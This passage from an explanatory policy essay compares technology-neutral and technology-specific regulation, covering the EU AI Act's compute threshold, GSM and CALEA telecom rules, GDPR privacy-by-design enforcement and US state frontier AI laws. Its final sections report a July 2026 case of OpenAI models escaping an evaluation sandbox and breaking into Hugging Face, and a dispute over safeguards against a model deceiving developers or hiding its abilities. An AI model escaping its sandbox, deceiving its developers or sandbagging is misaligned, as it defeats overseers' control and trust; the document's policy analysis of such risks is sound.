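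Meyers and colleagues concede that the compute threshold was useful at first, because it gave the Commission an initial list of models without a long argument over the Act's vaguer criteria. They expect it to matter less as the AI Office gains experience. Only a few companies train such models, so the office should eventually be able to assess each model individually.

### How specific rules extended the AI Act

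The threshold is only one part of the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, and together those rules have probably made the Act more durable. If negotiators had kept the Commission's original use-based design for the sake of neutrality, the Act would not have properly covered the models behind ChatGPT and would have been out of date before it took effect. A specific provision can make a statute last longer if it covers technology that the general wording misses.

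This does not refute the criticism by Meyers and colleagues. The Act's coverage lasted because legislators gave duties to the developers of general-purpose models, which the Act defines by the range of tasks they can perform. It did not depend on the 10^25 figure, since legislators could have kept the duties and chosen another test for the strictest class. The figure made those duties easy to apply in the first years, but it is also the part most likely to need changing.

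### Who can change the number

The AI Act requires the Commission to amend the thresholds by delegated act "when necessary", in light of developments such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold can also try to show that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, though under the Act this should succeed only "exceptionally".

The Commission has been slow to use its power. In 2025 it was preparing to tell member states about a plan to update the threshold, according to MLex, a regulatory news service. France and Germany wanted a higher figure to ease the burden on local companies, and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. In February 2026 an internal document listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).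 But in April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to an update, even though tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months.

California's procedure is slower on paper. Its Department of Technology must reassess the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, and recommend changes, but only the legislature can make them. Illinois and New York use the same compute figure. New York's original act also covered distilled models, which would have closed part of the gap that worries Meyers and colleagues, but legislators replaced this provision with California's language in March 2026. Developers now have one definition to follow in three states, but the definitions will diverge if California changes its number and the other two states don't.

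The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to replace these figures with a definition based on capabilities, which a federal agency would update regularly. That would fit the purpose of the laws better, but developers could no longer work out their duties before training. A compromise is to keep a compute figure as a trigger for testing and base further duties on the results.

Even a trigger needs updating. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in a study for the Joint Research Centre, propose regular review periods, with regulators and expert groups assessing the threshold between them. A legislature could also set the threshold at a fixed fraction of the largest known training run, so that it rose without a new decision. Regulators would then need reliable compute figures from every leading developer, and a company planning a model would have to guess how much its rivals were about to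 use.

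## Do mandates hold back innovation? The record of telecom rules

Few people in Utah wanted digital signatures, so Utah's law is a poor guide to whether a mandate slows a technology people want. Mobile telephony is a better test. In the 1990s Europe committed to one digital standard while the United States let several compete, and economists have compared the results. Europe later made its telecom rules neutral, which caused problems of its own. An American wiretapping law took a middle course, requiring a capability but leaving its design to industry.

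### How Europe chose GSM

Most Western European countries had a single analogue mobile system in the 1980s, but it often did not work with neighbouring countries' systems, so travellers could not use their phones abroad. In 1982 a body of European postal and telecom administrations set up a working party, the Groupe Spécial Mobile, to develop a common digital standard. The standard was named GSM after the group's initials, according to *Standards in wireless telephone networks* (Gandal, Salant and Waverman, 2003).

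In 1987 a European directive required member states to reserve part of the 900 MHz radio band for a digital service built to a common specification. That September, network operators from 13 countries signed an agreement to deploy GSM. The directive did not require anyone to buy GSM equipment, but it prevented operators from using the reserved frequencies for another digital system.

The US had done the opposite. In the early 1980s its telecom regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), approved a single analogue standard. When the FCC released new frequencies for digital phones in 1994, it let carriers choose among four standards: GSM, TDMA, iDEN and CDMA. By 2003 three of them had nearly equal nationwide coverage, although the FCC had not required national roaming.

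Europe had more than a million GSM users at the end of 1993, whereas the FCC did not finish its first auction of the new frequencies until March 1995. Part of Europe's lead therefore came from releasing frequencies earlier, which governments could have done without choosing a standard. But the promise of a single European market may have encouraged them to clear those frequencies.

### What the diffusion studies found

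Gruber and Verboven (2001), in *The evolution of markets under entry and standards regulation*, used annual data from 140 countries between 1981 and 1997. They assumed that mobile phones spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the market fills up. If *Y* people have a phone and *Y\** will eventually want one, the curve is

log[*Y* / (*Y\** − *Y*)] = *a* + *bt*

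where *t* is time, *a* measures how early a country started and *b* how fast phones spread. The study estimated how *b* changed when a country had two or more incompatible systems.

For analogue phones, competing systems lowered *b* by 0.06 to 0.07 a year in the more detailed versions of the model. If half of a country's eventual users would have a phone after ten years with a single standard, lowering *b* by 0.07 throughout those ten years would reduce that share to about a third.

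The result is less solid than it looks because those versions assume that all countries eventually reach the same level of adoption. When Gruber and Verboven let gaps between countries' starting levels persist, the estimated effect was 0.002, which is practically zero. They also mention that versions distinguishing between the analogue systems by quality gave effects larger than 0.07.

The digital estimates matter more for judging GSM, but they are very imprecise. Only eight countries had competing digital systems, and they supplied about 15 of the study's 1,050 yearly observations. All the estimates were negative, which suggests that competing standards slowed adoption, but the margins of error also included no effect and a benefit. Competition between digital operators had a clearer effect, raising *b* by 0.12 to 0.18 in the main versions. A country could get that benefit under either policy,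 because several companies can run networks on the same standard.

Koski and Kretschmer (2005), in *Entry, Standards and Competition*, studied only digital phones in richer countries during the 1990s. They estimated separately when service began, what it cost and how fast it spread. They also corrected for a bias in earlier work, which measured the spread of phones only in countries where companies had already found it profitable to launch. They found that a single standard led to earlier launches and faster adoption. But operators that shared a standard competed less aggressively on price than operators with rival standards, presumably because they had less to lose by falling behind.

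Neither study can separate the effect of a single standard from other differences between countries. Gandal and colleagues mention differences in roaming, in the fees networks charge one another to complete calls, and in who pays for a call to a mobile phone. American customers commonly paid to receive calls, which gave them a reason to keep their phones switched off. Governments also did not choose their policies at random, and a country that was good at organising a common standard may have been good at issuing licences too.

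### The rival technology that Europe later used

A mandate could speed up the adoption of current phone technology while delaying the next generation, so fast adoption does not by itself show innovation. The history of CDMA suggests this risk was real. CDMA lets many phones share the same frequencies at once and tells them apart by a code. The American company Qualcomm promoted it, while Nokia, Ericsson and Siemens favoured GSM. CDMA networks offered better data services than GSM at the time, and the open American market gave them customers.

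Both of the main third-generation (3G) standards then used coding methods derived from CDMA. Gruber and Verboven cite the economists Carl Shapiro and Hal Varian, who argued that the American approach may have slowed the spread of mobile phones but gave CDMA a chance to develop. Europe got the advantages of a common standard in the 1990s and could still adopt the rival technology later, because other countries had paid to develop it. If every large market had reserved its frequencies for GSM, operators might have had nowhere to show that CDMA worked.

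Europe again chose a standard early for 3G. Its standards institute approved WCDMA, which was incompatible with existing networks, before any equipment was available. The institute weighted votes by companies' European turnover, which favoured European manufacturers, and required a 71% majority. Qualcomm, which had little revenue in Europe, opposed a single mandatory standard and appealed to European and US regulators. The EU eventually allowed other 3G standards, but this made almost no difference because most European operators preferred WCDMA.

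At the end of January 2003, WCDMA had only 160,000 subscribers worldwide, while its main rival, CDMA2000, had almost 32 million. CDMA2000 was a simpler upgrade for existing CDMA networks. Gandal and colleagues warned that Europe's policy might be very costly. But WCDMA later overtook CDMA2000, and operators of both kinds of network adopted LTE for the fourth generation. A mandate's effects on later technology can take a decade to appear, and a study done too early may get even their direction wrong.

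Governments can also let designs compete before choosing one. Japan and Europe settled on standards for high-definition television early, and Japan's was an analogue system that digital technology soon overtook. The US encouraged several years of competition before choosing one, and Gandal and colleagues report general agreement that the US ended up with better technology.

### Reopening the GSM licences

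When the EU made technology neutrality a principle of telecom law in 2002, national regulators had already issued many licences that allowed only GSM, and the new principle did not change their terms. The directive that reserved part of the 900 MHz band for GSM was also still in force, so an operator could not simply replace GSM equipment with 3G equipment on the same frequencies.

In 2009 the EU amended the old directive to open the band to 3G and other systems that could operate alongside GSM. A separate reform that year required spectrum licences to be technology neutral, with limited exceptions for purposes such as preventing interference. It also encouraged service neutrality, which would in principle let a licence holder choose between telephony and broadcasting.

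Maxwell and Bourreau explain that existing operators still needed permission to convert their frequencies because the regulator first had to consider the effect on competition. Signals at 900 MHz travel farther and pass through walls better than those at the higher frequencies first used for 3G. An operator with an old GSM licence could therefore build a 3G network with fewer masts than a rival that had only the higher frequencies. If the change would distort the market, the regulator could redistribute the frequencies. Some of the drawbacks of the 1987 mandate thus appeared more than twenty years later, when regulators had to undo it without handing some companies a windfall.

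Even a neutral licence fits some technologies better than others. A GSM channel is 200 kHz wide, while the usual 3G channel in Europe is 5 MHz wide. An operator with 4 MHz in each direction has room for up to 20 GSM channels but not for one standard 3G channel, even if its licence allows both.

The layout of a band can also favour some technologies over others. Many plans pair one block of frequencies for signals from phones to masts with another for signals in the opposite direction. This suits technologies that send and receive on separate frequencies. It is a poor fit for broadcasters, who have little use for the return block, and for systems that take turns sending and receiving on one frequency. Engineers have to choose some layout, because neighbouring users would otherwise interfere with one another.

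### When neutral wording extends a rule

Neutral wording can also discourage investment. European regulators could make former telephone monopolies open their "metallic loops", the copper wires that run to people's homes, to competitors. The European Commission later removed the word "metallic" from the relevant market definition. Kamecke and Körber (2008) criticised this change in *Technological Neutrality in the EC Regulatory Framework for Electronic Communications*. They argued that "metallic" identified a network that was regulated because the companies had inherited it from the monopoly era, and did not express a preference for copper. Without the word, the definition could also cover fibre lines that companies had yet to pay for.

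According to Maxwell and Bourreau, several of the companies complained that uncertainty about access duties was holding back their investment in fibre. The companies had an interest in saying so, since they wanted a "regulatory holiday" for the new networks. But the complaint is plausible, because a company may not build an expensive network if it doesn't know whether it will have to share it.

### SkypeOut and Gmail

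The 2002 Framework Directive tried to define telecom services without naming a technology. It defined an "electronic communications service" as a service normally provided for payment that consisted "wholly or mainly in the conveyance of signals" on communications networks.

In *Skype v IBPT* (2019), the Court of Justice of the EU considered SkypeOut, a paid feature for calling ordinary phone numbers from a computer or smartphone. The Belgian regulator, IBPT, first asked Skype to register the service in 2011 and fined it €223,454 in 2016. Skype replied that it did not transmit signals itself. The caller's internet provider carried the call to a gateway, and telephone companies carried it from there.

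The Court ruled against Skype because the company was responsible to its customers for transmitting the signals, regardless of who owned the network. Skype charged its users and had contracts with the telephone companies that completed the calls, which would have been impossible without those contracts. A disclaimer in Skype's terms of service could not change this, because otherwise any company could escape the law by adding one. The ruling did not cover free calls between Skype users.

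Eight days later the same judges of the Court of Justice of the EU decided the Gmail case, *Google LLC v Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (2019). Germany's regulator had ruled in 2012 that Gmail was a telecom service. Google's servers do convey signals, since they split emails into packets, send them onto the internet and receive them at the other end. But the Court held that Gmail did not consist "wholly or mainly" in conveying signals, because internet providers and network operators did most of the conveying and were responsible for it. Google also ran some network infrastructure in Germany, but this did not make every service using it a telecom service.

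Although the directive's introduction said it covered "electronic mail conveyance services", Gmail, the largest email service in the world, fell outside it. Bird & Bird's *The Gmail judgment of the Court of Justice* explains the two judgments by distinguishing a service that starts a transmission others carry out from one that resells transmission as its own. It adds that the judgments did not settle the status of messaging apps.

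The definition did cover some internet calls, such as SkypeOut's paid calls to ordinary phone numbers. In Belgium, SkypeOut therefore had to comply with rules on data protection, security and access to emergency services, according to Eubelius' *SkypeOut is subject to the Electronic Communications Act* (2019).

The definition named no technology, but it assumed that the company serving the customer also mainly carried the signals. The internet separated these roles. By the time the Court ruled, eight years after IBPT's first letter, the EU had adopted a replacement law with a category for "interpersonal communications services". From December 2020, even services like Gmail had some duties, such as security (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2019). The new law still makes a technical distinction, treating services differently depending on whether they connect to ordinary phone numbers.

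### CALEA requires a capability but not a design

The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA), which Congress passed in 1994, combines a mandate with neutrality about design. Digital switches, mobile phones and call forwarding had made it harder for police to carry out court-approved wiretaps, and Congress wanted carriers to build networks in which wiretapping remained possible. The Act works in five steps:

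1. A carrier must be able to isolate a particular customer's communications, identify details such as the numbers dialled, and deliver both to the government away from the carrier's premises. It must do this unobtrusively and protect everyone else's communications.
2. Law enforcement agencies may not require a specific design, or forbid a carrier to adopt a particular kind of equipment or service.
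3. Industry bodies can write technical standards after consulting law enforcement. A carrier that follows a published standard is in compliance, but it may use another method that provides the required capabilities. The standard is therefore a safe harbour.
4. If no standard exists, the carrier still has to provide the capabilities. Anyone who considers a standard inadequate can ask the FCC to set requirements.
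5. A court can order a carrier to comply and impose a penalty of up to $10,000 a day.

This leaves carriers free to change their networks and gives those that want certainty a clear way to comply. But people then fight over the standard instead of the statute. Industry published its first standard in 1997. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) thought it was too weak and asked for nine more functions, while privacy groups thought parts of it went too far. The FCC ordered six of the nine in 1999. A federal appeals court sent four of those back the next year because the FCC had not justified them properly, and the FCC reinstated them in 2002.

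Congress exempted "information services" from CALEA but let the FCC extend the Act to services that replaced a substantial part of the local telephone system. In 2005 the FCC used this power to cover broadband providers and internet calling services connected to the telephone network, and a court upheld the decision in 2006. Letting a regulator extend a functional definition was much faster here than the European litigation over SkypeOut, but it also let an agency widen surveillance duties without a new vote in Congress.

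There is little evidence about whether CALEA slowed innovation, because no comparable American phone industry was exempt from it. One provision did protect new designs, by not requiring a carrier to decrypt a customer's messages unless the carrier supplied the encryption and has the information needed to undo it. Carriers could therefore offer encryption that they could not break, which a stricter mandate might have prohibited.

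### Salt Typhoon and the wiretap systems

In autumn 2024, news organisations reported that a group of Chinese hackers, which security researchers call Salt Typhoon, had broken into several American telecom companies. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the hackers might have had access to the systems that carriers use to respond to wiretap orders.

The FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency confirmed part of this in a joint statement on November 13, 2024. Hackers linked to China had stolen customers' call records and compromised the private communications of a limited number of people, most of them involved in government or politics. They had also copied some information that law enforcement had requested under court orders. A foreign intelligence service could use such information to learn which of its agents the US was watching.

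The statement does not establish that the hackers entered through the wiretap systems or used them to set up their own taps. In August 2025, American agencies and their foreign partners published a technical advisory on a group of hackers that overlaps with Salt Typhoon. It describes attacks on routers through known flaws that operators could have fixed. Such an attack could have exposed call records even on a network with no interception system. The official evidence therefore supports the fairly narrow conclusion that court-ordered surveillance creates a valuable collection of information for hackers to steal.

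An earlier case in Greece is stronger evidence about the interception capability itself. In 2004 and 2005, intruders tapped about 100 mobile phones on Vodafone's Greek network, including the prime minister's. Vassilis Prevelakis and Diomidis Spinellis reconstructed the attack in *The Athens Affair* (2007). The network's switches contained software for lawful interception, and the intruders planted a program that turned it on. Vodafone had not installed the companion system for managing authorised taps, so its staff had no ordinary way to notice the intruders' taps.

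CALEA tries to limit this danger by requiring that any interception inside a carrier's premises have legal authorisation and that an employee of the carrier activate it. In January 2025 the FCC went further, ruling that the Act obliges carriers to secure their networks against unlawful access. In November 2025, under new leadership, it withdrew the ruling, saying it had misread the statute.

A technology-neutral rule still carries the risk, because every design must include a way for someone other than the two callers to listen. Carriers can choose their own designs, so one flaw may not affect them all. Better security can also make the access harder to abuse, but lawmakers can avoid the risk entirely only by not requiring the capability.

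### What carries over to AI

GSM's main benefit came from coordination. A traveller's phone was more useful if foreign networks used the same standard, and manufacturers could make handsets more cheaply for a single large market. That benefit had limits even in telephony. Gandal and colleagues point out that customers of rival American networks could call each other without a common standard, as long as the networks were connected.

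Most AI safeguards do not need this kind of coordination. If one developer filters out requests for weapons advice and another removes the dangerous knowledge during training, the difference makes neither safeguard less effective. Mandating one method would still risk lock-in, but without the coordination benefit that helped justify GSM. Supporters of such a mandate would have to rely on other advantages, such as easier inspection.

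Some exceptions involve information that has to pass between organisations. Meyers and colleagues propose standard formats for reporting AI incidents across industries, with protection for trade secrets and security. If one company records a failure as a "tool error" and another records the same kind of failure as a "permissions breach", a regulator may not notice that they have a common cause. Labels hidden in AI-generated images also need a shared format so that any browser or social network can read them. In these cases a law can standardise the format of the information without prescribing how a developer makes its model safe.

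Europe was also able to make up for its early choice because CDMA had developed elsewhere. Alternatives may be less likely to develop elsewhere in AI, where a few companies sell the same models around the world. If a large market required a particular safeguard, a developer might build it into the model it sells everywhere to avoid maintaining two versions. Other countries would then have fewer alternatives to learn from, even if their own laws were neutral.

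CALEA is most relevant to rules that would give someone outside the company access to a model or control over it. A law might require developers to let inspectors examine a model's internal workings, or to let an official shut it down remotely. Leaving the design open could make such a rule cheaper and more durable, but a thief who stole the inspector's credentials could still use them. Critics of controls built into AI chips raise the same objection.

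## Can open-ended duties be enforced? Privacy by design and the US state frontier laws

CALEA specified the capability that every carrier had to provide, so a regulator could at least tell when it was missing. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, is much vaguer. It requires organisations to build privacy into their systems but lets them decide how. Its record offers some evidence on how often a regulator can prove that a company broke an open-ended duty, the question behind the earlier deterrence example. The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois are open-ended in a different way, because each developer writes the plan that the state then holds it to.

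### What Article 25 requires

Article 25 of the GDPR applies to the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. A hospital is the controller of its patient records even if it bought the software from someone else. The controller must take "appropriate technical and organisational measures" to put the law's principles into effect, when it designs a system and while it runs it. One principle is data minimisation, which means using no more personal data than the purpose requires.

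What is appropriate depends on the state of the art, the cost, the nature and purpose of the processing, and the likelihood and severity of the risks to people. A hospital therefore has to do more than a shop with a mailing list. These qualifiers keep the duty reasonable, but they also let a company defend itself by arguing that a better safeguard did not exist yet, cost too much or addressed a risk that seemed remote at the time.

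The article mentions one technique, pseudonymisation, and only as an example. A research team might replace patients' names with codes and store the list matching codes to names separately, so that a thief who copied the research files would not know whose they were. The team may use another method if it works as well. Even if the team pseudonymised everything, it could still break the law, for instance by collecting data it had no use for.

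The article's second paragraph is more specific. By default, a controller may process only the data that each purpose requires, and it may not make personal data accessible to an indefinite number of people unless the person concerned acts to allow it. An inspector can check much of this by opening a new account and looking at the settings.

A company that breaks Article 25 can be fined up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

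### How the duty stayed open

The European Commission's 2012 proposal for the GDPR would have let the Commission adopt further requirements for privacy by design, including for particular sectors, products and services, and set technical standards. Parliament and the member states removed both powers as part of a wider cut to the rule-making authority that the Commission had proposed for itself. The final text lets controllers use an approved certificate as evidence of compliance, but that evidence is not conclusive.

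The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, filled some of the gap with guidelines that it finalised in October 2020. They do not prescribe any technology. A measure can be anything from advanced software to basic staff training, as long as it is effective and the controller can show that it is. The Board suggests doing this with performance indicators or a written explanation of why the measure should work. As in the AI Act, the state of the art changes over time, so a system that once complied may stop complying. A controller may choose a cheap measure over an expensive one if both work, but may not use cost as an excuse for failing to comply.

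While the proposal was still under negotiation, Hildebrandt and Tielemans (2013), in *Data Protection by Design and Technology Neutral Law*, argued that achieving a neutral aim sometimes requires a technology-specific law. They distinguished three objectives of technology neutrality. Earlier sections discussed two of them, protecting innovation and making laws last. The third, which they call compensation, supports specific rules. A new technology can weaken a right even if the law stays the same, and legislators may then have to write a rule about that technology to restore the earlier protection.

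The EU's cookie rule is a possible but awkward example. Websites could track people in ways that legislators had not expected when they wrote older privacy law, so the EU required consent before anyone stores or reads information on a user's device, with some exceptions. The rule was specific enough to cover this tracking, but it also filled the web with consent banners that most people dismiss without reading. Hildebrandt and Tielemans give a good reason for specific law where a general right has stopped working, but legislators still have to choose a remedy that restores that right.

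### What regulators have punished

The Irish Data Protection Commission has made several of the largest Article 25 decisions, because Meta and TikTok have their European headquarters in Dublin.

| Company | What went wrong | When | Decision | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deutsche Wohnen | Archive could not delete old tenants' data | 2017–2019 | 2019 | €14.5 million |
| Meta | Strangers could match phone numbers to profiles in bulk | 2018–2019 | 2022 | €265 million |
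| TikTok | Children's accounts were public by default | 2020 | 2023 | €345 million, including other breaches |
| Meta | A design flaw exposed accounts to hackers | 2018 | 2024 | €251 million, €240 million of it under Article 25 |
| Luka (Replika) | A chatbot had no working age check | 2023 | 2025 | €5 million, including other breaches |

The 2022 case against Meta rested entirely on Article 25. Facebook and Instagram had tools that let people upload their phone contacts to find friends who used the service. Scrapers could upload huge lists of numbers and collect the matching profiles. In April 2021, a dataset covering about 533 million Facebook users appeared online. The Irish regulator did not need to show that anyone had hacked Meta, because the tools had worked as designed. It found that Meta had not taken adequate measures against this use, fined the company and ordered it to make specific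 changes.

The 2024 case was closer to an ordinary security failure. Facebook's "View As" feature showed users how their profile looked to someone else. Combined with a video uploader, it could generate a token that gave full access to the other person's account. In September 2018, attackers used such tokens to get into about 29 million accounts, some 3 million of them in Europe. Nobody drafting Article 25 could have listed this flaw in advance, but its general duty to design systems safely still covered it, which is the strongest argument for drafting the law this way.

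TikTok's case is more revealing because regulators easily made one finding in the investigation but could not make another. The Irish regulator could establish from the settings that the accounts of children aged 13 to 17 were public by default during the second half of 2020, so anyone could see what they posted. It also found that a "family pairing" feature let an adult link to a child's account without TikTok checking that the adult was the child's parent or guardian.

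Other regulators wanted a finding that TikTok's age checks, which were meant to keep out children under 13, had also broken Article 25. The European Data Protection Board had serious doubts about the checks and thought children could easily get around them. But it decided that it did not have enough information to find a breach. In particular, it did not know enough about the state of the art in 2020 to establish what better checks would have looked like.

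This is a real case of the proof problem from the deterrence example. Regulators did well where Article 25 came close to a bright line, such as "not public by default", or where a large failure had already exposed the weakness, but badly where they had to compare a company's safeguard with the best available alternative. We can't estimate a success rate from a handful of prominent cases, though, and we rarely hear about cases that regulators never investigated because they expected to lose.

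Courts have made open-ended duties somewhat easier to enforce. In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the EU ruled on the GDPR's separate article on security in a case about a hack of Bulgaria's tax agency. It held that a breach does not by itself prove that the safeguards were inadequate, but that a controller sued for damages must prove that they were appropriate. A legislature can therefore narrow the gap in enforceability between open-ended and specific duties without naming a safeguard, by requiring companies to prove that the safeguards they chose were appropriate.

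### Before the harm or after it

Most of these decisions came long after the problem. Six years passed between the attack on Facebook accounts and the fine for it. Companies often appeal large fines, which can delay payment by years. Article 25 applies from the moment a company starts designing a system, but regulators have used it mainly to judge failures that journalists, hackers or users had already exposed.

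Deutsche Wohnen, a German landlord, is an exception. Berlin's regulator inspected its archive in 2017 and told it to change a system that could not delete tenants' old pay slips, bank statements and other records. In 2019 the company still had not fixed it, and the regulator fined it without waiting for a leak. But a Berlin court closed the case in 2021 because the order did not attribute the breach to a particular person in the company. In 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that regulators may fine a company directly, though only for a breach it committed intentionally or negligently. The regulator had acted early and the facts were easy to check, but it still spent years arguing about procedure.

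Italy's regulator also acted fairly early against Replika, a virtual-friend chatbot. In February 2023 it ordered Replika's American developer, Luka, to stop processing Italian users' data after the chatbot gave replies unsuitable for children in tests. Luka said that minors could not use the service but had no way to check users' ages. The regulator fined Luka in 2025, when it also found that the age check Luka had since added was still deficient.

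Regulators have had more success at an early stage with a duty to write something down. The GDPR requires a controller to assess risky processing before it begins. In June 2023 Google postponed the European launch of its chatbot Bard after the Irish regulator said it had not received such an assessment or a detailed briefing. Bard launched in the EU a month later, with some changes. The regulator could point to a missing document without having to prove that the chatbot was unsafe. This is the main practical attraction of management-based rules, which American legislators have made the basis of their frontier AI laws.

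### Companies that make the tools

Article 25 does not directly bind a company that only makes software for others to use. The GDPR's introduction says that producers "should be encouraged" to consider data protection when they design products, and the Board calls them key enablers. If a clinic buys a booking system that cannot delete old records, the clinic is responsible, although only the vendor can change the code.

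The law relies on customers to put pressure on vendors, which works only if the customer is large enough. In March 2024 the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees EU institutions under a parallel regulation, found that the European Commission's use of Microsoft 365 broke data protection rules. It addressed its orders to the Commission, not to Microsoft. The Commission then obtained changes, including new contract terms, and the supervisor closed the case in July 2025. A small customer, such as a village clinic, would not have had the leverage to obtain these changes. The EU has since passed the Cyber Resilience Act, which puts security duties directly on manufacturers of connected products. Most of these duties apply from December 2027.

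The American frontier AI laws also put their duties on the maker, which in their case is the model's developer.

### What the state laws require

California's SB 53 grew out of a stricter bill, SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent their models from causing critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and convened a group of experts, whose work shaped SB 53, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). SB 53 relies on the published framework that each large developer must follow, rather than on a general duty of reasonable care.

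Besides capability thresholds and security, the framework must cover the developer's safeguards, its use of outside assessors and the risks from models it uses only internally. The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If the developer makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It must also send the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. As the law firm ZwillGen explains, the developer may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about its risks or its compliance.

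Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law*. The law protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger or a violation.

New York's RAISE Act closely follows this design. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes it as harmonising with California's law instead of adding to a patchwork. The Act sets a stricter deadline for reporting incidents, at 72 hours, and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeated violations. Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* observes that regulators seem less interested in dictating how developers achieve safety than in making them show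 they have thought rigorously about the risks.

The most important new element is Illinois's requirement that large developers hire an independent auditor every year. The governor signed the act on July 6, 2026, and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit requirement as the first in any state. The duties to report to the state and protect whistleblowers begin in January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the framework and audit duties begin a year later.

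All three are management-based rules, because they leave the thresholds, tests and safeguards to the developer. The incident deadlines are more specific, but they only set when a developer must tell the state about a failure and don't prescribe how to prevent one.

Bailey, in a report for AEI, considers it a strength that such laws hold developers to their own safety commitments. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, found that the state bills that became law largely mirror what the industry was already doing. That made compliance cheaper and the bills easier to pass. It also meant that the main change for a developer with a published framework was that breaking its commitments became illegal.

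### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

A test of this arrangement came within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it had rated a "high" cybersecurity risk under its own framework. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of breaking the law. The group said that the framework required extra safeguards to stop such a model from deceiving its developers or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

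OpenAI replied that it needed these safeguards only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It considered the framework's wording ambiguous and had clarified its intent in the safety report released with the model. It also had no definitive way to measure this autonomy, so it relied on substitute tests and its own experts' opinion to judge that the model lacked it.

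To win a case, the attorney general would first have to show what the framework meant. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, did not think the framework was ambiguous. But SB 53 excuses good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances, and OpenAI could rely on this if accused of misleading the public about its compliance. If OpenAI's reading of the framework was right, the state would then have to show that the model had long-range autonomy, which OpenAI itself could not measure directly. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

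The state might have found it easier to prove a breach of a statute that listed the safeguards. But the dispute also shows a problem peculiar to rules that companies write for themselves, which is that a company can make a breach harder to prove by writing vaguely. Suppose one developer promises that "two named managers will approve each release after a ten-day review", and another promises to "conduct appropriate internal review". If both rush out a model after three days, only the first has clearly broken the law. SB 53 therefore gives a developer's lawyers a reason to remove precise commitments from the company's framework, even if its safety team wants them there.

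A developer can also change its framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* reports that each of the three leading developers has walked back or worked around its safety commitments in the past two years. SB 53 requires a developer to explain a material change, which may be embarrassing, but does not let the state reject the change. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, described the law to Nolan as a low floor that lets companies choose their own plan, requires them to communicate honestly about it, and lets them change it when they need to.

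The state could limit this problem by requiring more detail. In their Carnegie report on the first year of SB 53, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list how detailed the frameworks should be among the choices California is making as it implements the law. They argue for the law because it produces evidence for later policy, but a vague framework produces very little. If every developer had to disclose its capability thresholds, the tests it ran and the result that would stop a release, outsiders could at least compare them, and the state would not have to decide which threshold was right.

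### What outsiders can check

Anyone can check whether a developer has published a framework and a report on each new model, but checking whether its staff follow the framework usually requires information from inside the company. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objected that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so the state must depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

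The Illinois audits should improve on this. The developer must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of its published documents, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The auditor must have expertise in frontier-model safety and no financial conflict of interest, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The audit report must assess the developer's internal controls and whether the developer substantially complied with the law. The developer must then publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, an auditor could have read the internal messages about what the framework meant and examined the tests behind OpenAI's judgement on autonomy.

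But the audits check whether companies comply with "their own standards", in the words of the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). Suppose a framework commits the developer to asking a model 50 questions about biological weapons before release. An auditor can confirm that staff asked all 50 and recorded the answers, but the developer may pass even if the questions were too easy. More generally, Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that no American law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate.

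The penalties are also small for companies of this size. For a developer with yearly revenue of $20 billion, the maximum fine for violating Article 25 of the GDPR would be 2% of that, or $400 million. To reach the same amount under SB 53, the attorney general would have to prove 400 separate violations, each serious enough for the maximum penalty. A developer may care more about bad publicity or provoking a stricter law, but the fine alone would rarely change when it releases a valuable model.

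### The Hugging Face attack and the lawsuit against OpenAI

When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, SB 53 did not require the company to report it, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Most of the law's categories of critical safety incident involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, and the attack caused none of these. Another category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, but not if this happens in an evaluation designed to elicit it. KQED reads this exclusion as covering OpenAI's evaluation, though lawyers could argue about whether a test of hacking ability is designed to elicit an escape.

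The gap matters because near misses are the best evidence about catastrophes that have not happened yet. Even when an incident is reportable, the developer reports it to the Office of Emergency Services, not to the public. The office must begin publishing anonymised summaries in January 2027, so the law's first year produced no official public count of reported incidents.

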